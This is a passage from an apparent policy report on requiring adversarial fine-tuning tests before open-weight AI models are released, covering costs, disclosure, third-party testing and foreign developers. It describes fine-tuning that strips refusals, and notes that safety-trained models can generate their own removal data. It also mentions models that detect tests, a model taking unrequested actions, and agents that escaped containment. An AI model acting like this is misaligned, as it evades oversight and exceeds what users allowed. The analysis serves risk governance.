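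Zero successes in 41 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9 per cent, if the attempts were independent, which is still far below the leaders' rate of nearly half. Kimi K3 would have easily passed a test that compared it with closed frontier models on this skill.

The July result does not show that Kimi K3 was below High. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity even though Sol and Terra, which could find flaws and produce parts of exploits, could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. The result also did not show how much Moonshot would soon improve the model with further training.

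### Risks without a score

A model can pass every test described so far and still be dangerous in ways that nobody measured. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss left out self-improvement. That was probably reasonable for a model released in 2025, since OpenAI judged in July 2026 that even GPT-5.6 had not reached the High threshold in that area. But a law that made the omission permanent would leave self-improvement untested as open-weight models approached that threshold.

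OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for mass persuasion. Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework sets separate limits for large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and notes that people who have the weights can remove the hidden marks that identify AI-written text. There is no agreed score at which a model becomes too persuasive to release.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it, is even harder to fit into such a test. The framework leaves it out of its list of open-weight risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, but includes a commitment to add it if that changes. This argument concerns only the risk that open models add compared with closed ones, so both kinds could still pose a high absolute risk.

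After publishing a model's weights, a developer cannot correct a fault that appears later. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 rarely goes beyond what the user intended, for example by taking actions nobody had asked for, but does so more often than its predecessor. OpenAI can retrain the model it serves to customers. Adversarial fine-tuning would not help find such faults, because it measures what a model can do when someone trains it to cause harm, and these faults appear without such training. Other tests may also miss them, because models are increasingly able to distinguish a test from real use.

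The same kind of test does reveal something about protective dispositions. A disposition is a tendency in how a model behaves rather than a skill. One example is refusing to help a small group seize power illegally, say by planning a coup or rigging an election. There is little reason to expect this refusal to survive anti-refusal training better than others do. According to the framework, an attacker doesn't have to write the training examples, because a safety-trained model can be induced to produce them.

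A regulator can therefore assume that the disposition will not last once someone with the weights wants to remove it. How much harm follows is a separate matter. Roughly,

added harm = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

where *N* is the number of groups that would try to seize power with the modified model, *p*₁ is their chance of success with it, *p*₀ is their chance without it, and *H* is the damage if they succeed. Removing the refusal shows that the model will no longer stand in the way. It gives no value for any of the four quantities.

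Two models might both refuse 95 per cent of such requests before the attack and none afterwards. One can draft propaganda about as well as a competent press officer. The other can run a surveillance operation that would otherwise need hundreds of officials, some of whom might refuse to take part or might warn the public. The fine-tuning results are identical, but *p*₁ − *p*₀ could be far larger for the second model. To tell the models apart, testers would have to measure how much of the officials' work each can do. In biology, laboratory trials give at least a rough idea of how much a model adds to a person's chances. No comparable trial exists for a coup, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one.

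The result also barely distinguishes one model from another. All 21 models that Hossain and colleagues attacked would have failed a rule requiring refusals to survive fine-tuning, so such a rule would amount to a ban on open weights. But if the test ignored refusals, developers would get no credit for including them, even though most users never try to remove them and they may still stop an impulsive or poorly equipped offender.

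Developers could also fine-tune the model on ordinary material, such as customer-service records or medical notes, and check which refusals remain. This test would estimate how long refusals last when people fine-tune the model without trying to remove them, which adversarial fine-tuning cannot show.

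## Who runs the test, what is published and who is bound

A developer that tests its own model has a reason not to attack it very hard, because it can release the model only if the attack falls short. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. An AI developer could weaken the attack without falsifying anything, by stopping training early or keeping a poor setting, and either choice would look like ordinary engineering judgement.

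### Self-testing and the alternatives

Developers do have an advantage as testers, since they know the model and have software that suits it. A less well-equipped outside team might reach a lower score and make the model look safer than it is. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of leading AI developers, accordingly treats outside assessment as a complement to internal testing. It distinguishes three purposes:

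- Confirmation checks the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun the tests (replication), examine whether the tests measure the right thing (methodology review), or ask whether the results justify the conclusion (holistic review).
- Robustness assessment means that outsiders test the model with methods of their own, including attacks on its safeguards.
- Supplementation means that outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff for its own assessment.

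METR notes that its work on gpt-oss was what the Forum calls a methodology review. SecureBio's tests come closest to the Forum's category of supplementation. The table applies the Forum's categories to OpenAI's test.

| Arrangement | What it caught or could have caught | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | Weaknesses its staff looked for, such as poor debugging of protocols | Blind spots the staff share; a decision to stop too soon |
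| Methodology review (METR) | A benchmark that overestimated performance; a gap in the training data | Mistakes in running the attack |
| Supplementation (SecureBio) | Abilities that OpenAI's own biology tests did not cover | A weak attack, since SecureBio tested the model OpenAI had already fine-tuned |
| Replication | Errors in scoring or software | Attacks that OpenAI never tried |
| Holistic review | A conclusion that the scores do not support, if OpenAI disclosed its pass mark | Anything missing from the documents |
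| Independent attack on the weights | Gains from better data or software, two gaps OpenAI acknowledged | Gains that require OpenAI's own training tools |

Replicating an attack costs less than developing a new one, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors mostly repeat results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Under a legal pass mark, this practice would reward careless developers, because a weak attack produces a score well below the threshold, which would go unchecked. Regulators would therefore have to repeat some tests at random. Suppose a weak attack saves a developer $2 million and regulators recheck one release in ten. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to make the weak attack unprofitable on average, and more if the developer also gained from releasing a model that should have failed. The recheck would also have to finish before publication.

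An independent attack with full access to the weights deals with the incentive more directly. Developers usually object that weights are trade secrets, and the Forum advises giving assessors only the minimum information they need. This objection is weak when the developer plans to release the weights a few weeks later, though an early leak would still do damage if the model then failed the test, and the developer may want to keep its training data and software private. Outsiders could choose the data, targets and stopping point but run the attack on the developer's machines with its software, which would combine independence with good tools. The main obstacle is a shortage of qualified people. The Forum reports that few organisations can do such work and that experts who know both elicitation and the relevant science are scarce.

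### Testing by a government institute

A government institute could use any of these methods. It earns nothing from a release, and it may have classified information about likely attackers that companies cannot obtain. The objections concern legal power, politics and secrecy.

In the United States, the president probably cannot order such tests without a new act of Congress. President Biden required AI testing in a 2023 order, which President Trump rescinded in 2025. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) conclude that forcing a company to hand over a model does not fit neatly into any of the law's powers. They propose instead that companies voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before general release. That may be enough to run existing benchmarks,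 but a serious fine-tuning attack could easily take longer.

Officials might also use a test to punish companies they dislike. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, cites an essay in which Amodei argued that government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model after a third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein contrasts that proposal with the June 2026 export directive against Anthropic's models, which he calls "standardless". The voluntary federal framework has a similar problem. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration has not published the framework and that it remains unclear which models it covers.

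These are good reasons to separate the people who run the attack from the people who decide on the release, and to publish the standard they apply. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. When American courts review licensing of speech, they generally look for clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge. All three would also help a developer whose model an official had blocked for political reasons.

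### What the test would cost

OpenAI's test assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. Matching that budget would cost between $1 million and just under $10 million per model, or about a quarter to more than twice what training gpt-oss-120b probably cost. OpenAI may have spent a quite different amount on the test itself. Specialist staff, expert graders and secure machines would cost extra.

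Paskov and colleagues counted 37 families of open-weight models released in 16 months. At $1 million to $10 million in computing per attack, one attack on each family would have cost $37 million to $370 million. Five attacks on the most capable families would have cost $5 million to $50 million. The cost of the rule therefore depends largely on how many models it covers.

Exempting most models from testing has wide support. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, welcomes industry proposals that would test the most capable models from any country and fully exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies only to models whose capabilities "in risk-relevant domains" approach or match the frontier, to avoid creating friction for the rest of the open ecosystem. Judging capability by domain is important because a model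 trained only on DNA might do badly on every general benchmark and still be the most dangerous biological model available.

Nobody knows how dangerous a model can become until someone has attacked it. A two-stage test could reduce this problem. Casper and colleagues observe that testing every kind of tampering exhaustively would take a prohibitive amount of computing, although a single attack can take very little. In the first stage, every developer above a modest size could remove its model's refusals, fine-tune it briefly on public data and report the scores. Only models that came near the threshold would then undergo an attack that uses much more computing.

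The first stage would need a wide margin, because a model that looks harmless after a short attack might still improve a lot with further training, as Kimi K3 did. But a margin wide enough to allow for that would send many ordinary models to the second stage.

A shared laboratory could keep its specialists employed between releases and reuse its datasets, graders, secure machines and existing scores for rival models. The Frontier Model Forum wants secure test environments and sustainable funding for assessors. If developers could choose and pay their own testers, the testers might compete by being lenient. Funding the tests through a levy based on each developer's spending on training, and having a regulator assign the tester, would weaken that incentive and put most of the cost on large companies.

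### What outsiders need to know

Outsiders can't properly judge a statement that the fine-tuned model "remained below our threshold" unless they know what kind of attacker the test imitated and how much effort went into the attack, measured in processor-hours, staff time and training runs. It also helps to know whether the score was still rising when the developer stopped.

The scores should cover the released model, a version without refusals and the fully fine-tuned version, so that readers can tell whether a model refuses a task or is unable to do it. McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, also ask for margins of error, the number of test runs and results under alternative conditions. They want developers to state how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone involved disagreed with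 the conclusion. A record of disagreement would be especially useful to a regulator, because a tester who thought the attack was too weak could say so.

Their standard also calls for a developer to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it set these conditions in advance. OpenAI told METR that it had set them in advance for gpt-oss in biology but did not reveal the thresholds. A developer that wanted to keep its pass mark private until release could, before testing, give a regulator a sealed copy or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Readers could later check that the pass mark had not changed.

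Full reporting would let other researchers see when an attack was weak, which they cannot do for an internal test such as Moonshot's. It would not make the attack stronger, and McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test.

### What could help attackers

The details a reader would need to reproduce the attack would also help a criminal carry it out. The table shows one way to divide the material.

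| Subject | Public report | Confidential file |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skill, money and time assumed | Intelligence about real groups |
| Effort | Processor-hours, staff time, number of runs | Code and training settings |
| Data | Type and quantity | The datasets, and which of them raised the score most |
| Results | Scores before and after, with margins of error | Answers to dangerous questions |
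| Pass mark | The score and the reasons for it | Test questions that developers could train on |

Even the public column carries some risk. Attackers can use the scores to find models that passed narrowly, whose weights are the most promising starting point. But the more capable attackers can run similar tests themselves, so withholding the scores would not protect the public from them.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. In the EU, the reports that Code of Practice signatories send to the AI Office could serve the same purpose.

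Companies may fear that the regulator will leak their information. Ball and Frazier warn that unless the US cybersecurity agency CISA handles information about models as carefully as it handles reports of software flaws, laboratories may conclude that "cooperation invites leakage rather than partnership". The risk grows if several countries demand the same file. Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Inspectors could reduce the number of copies by reading the most dangerous material on the developer's premises and taking away only their notes and conclusions.

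The harmful model needs more protection than any document. A successful attack leaves the developer with a file that a criminal might otherwise spend months and millions of dollars making. A thief could use it without a data centre, since a model like gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor. The EU Code's duty to guard a model's weights ends when a signatory publishes them, so a rule that required the attack should explicitly require the developer to protect the unpublished harmful version for as long as it exists. If the developer has trained the model to break into networks, it also has to contain the model during the test. OpenAI failed to contain its agents in July 2026.

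Deleting the file after the test would remove the target but make replication harder. To allow replication, the developer could store the data and settings separately and rebuild the model if an auditor asked. The developer would then have to pay for part of the attack again, which is probably reasonable when the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Developers in other countries

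A developer in Beijing can upload a model's weights, and people in almost every country can download them the same day. Critics of a national rule therefore expect it to burden domestic companies without reducing the danger. An article in Lawfare rejects a broader version of this argument, that any U.S. limits on American AI companies would give China the advantage. Still, anyone proposing a national test has to explain how it would bind foreign developers.

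Governments have some influence over foreign developers through market access. The EU AI Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Chinese developers that sell API access or support to European customers could lose revenue if they ignored a testing rule, but a research group that gives away its weights and sells nothing would have no revenue at risk. Governments could also require hosting sites to ask for evidence of a test before listing a capable model, though users could still find the file elsewhere.

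Export controls fit the problem badly, because a country can control only what leaves its own territory, and Chinese weights start outside the United States. Khawam (September 2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". Khawam begins with the June directive, which required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide. It could do this because it ran the models itself, whereas a developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies other people run.

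American export rules have so far left published weights unrestricted. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says the Biden administration's rule of January 2025 controlled the export of certain closed weights but excluded published ones. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. A government could still require an American developer to test a model before first uploading it. For foreign developers, the remaining option is to restrict chip sales, a less precise control that applies earlier, before training. Amodei argues that restricting sales of advanced chips to China hampers the training of models beyond the reach of American law. Such a restriction may make those models less capable, but it gives their developers no reason to test them.

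The Chinese government is the most effective regulator of a Chinese developer. Amodei thinks testing has to be global to work, and believes limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing open-weight risks "an area of mutual interest" because the models spread across borders. It also states that assessing the models' worst case requires analysing the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning.

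China's own position is unsettled. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and, in the same speech, for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a commitment to both aims, with no decision yet on how to balance them. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse such as software that writes and modifies malware by itself. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. A licence required before first publication could naturally include a fine-tuning test, though AsiaOne reports no such requirement.

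The United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026. They could use the dialogue to agree on a common test. Each country would attack its own developers' models and share the scores, so they wouldn't need to exchange harmful models. Washington would be in a weak position to ask for this now, because American open-weight models are exempt even from the voluntary federal review, as Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

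Even without an agreement, a government can download a foreign model and run the adversarial fine-tuning test itself. The result would come too late to stop the release, but the government could use it to tell hospitals, software companies and laboratories that screen DNA orders what to prepare for.

### Companies that retrain and republish

A developer's test covers attacks that start from its own model. Someone else may improve the model for a legitimate purpose and publish the new weights, like the biotechnology start-up that METR said was outside its review. Suppose the original model scores 50 after the developer's attack, below the threshold of 60. The start-up then trains it for a year on laboratory data and publishes the new version, which scores 63 after the same attack. Anyone can now download a model that would have failed the test, even though the original developer tested properly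 and the start-up meant no harm.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) compare three options for the EU and Britain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. Lawmakers could place duties on the original developer, place duties on those who modify the model, or rely on voluntary guidance and clearer rules about who pays for harm.

Duties on the original developer are the easiest to enforce, because there are few such companies and most have money. These duties could include limiting what customers may change. This works when customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's own service, but once a developer publishes the weights, it can limit changes only through its licence. When testing the model, it would have to anticipate later improvements, and Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can predict the risks of every modification.

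Those who modify a model know better than its original developer what they have changed. Williams and colleagues suggest that a rule could require them to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. But they are numerous, scattered around the world and often small, and they may know too little about the original model to assess it. According to the EU AI Act's preamble, a modified model can become a new one, but the AI Office has indicated that it expects very few companies that modify models to fall within the rules.

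A narrow duty to test would avoid much of the burden. It could apply only to companies that publish modified weights of an already capable model, and only if they have trained it in a dangerous field or a cheap screening test shows a clear rise in dangerous ability. The amount of computing power used for fine-tuning would be a poor trigger, because harmful fine-tuning can take very little, while harmless fine-tuning, such as teaching a model Portuguese, can take a great deal.

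The law could exempt copies whose only change is that they no longer refuse requests, because a proper test of the original model would already have removed its refusals. Many of the people who upload such copies are anonymous and would ignore the law. Heavily retraining a large model takes money and staff, so the companies most able to push a model over the threshold are also easier for a regulator to find.

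Liability law alone offers less protection. The prospect of a lawsuit may make a start-up more careful, but no start-up could pay for the damage from an epidemic. Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for everyone and duties on original developers. Meanwhile, governments would monitor companies that modify models and prepare targeted duties in case those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

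A start-up could hardly afford a seven-figure attack for each new version. A shared facility that had kept the data and settings from the original test could run the same attack on the modified model for much less than a new one would cost to design. The facility would have to add data from the start-up's own field, where the model is most likely to have changed.
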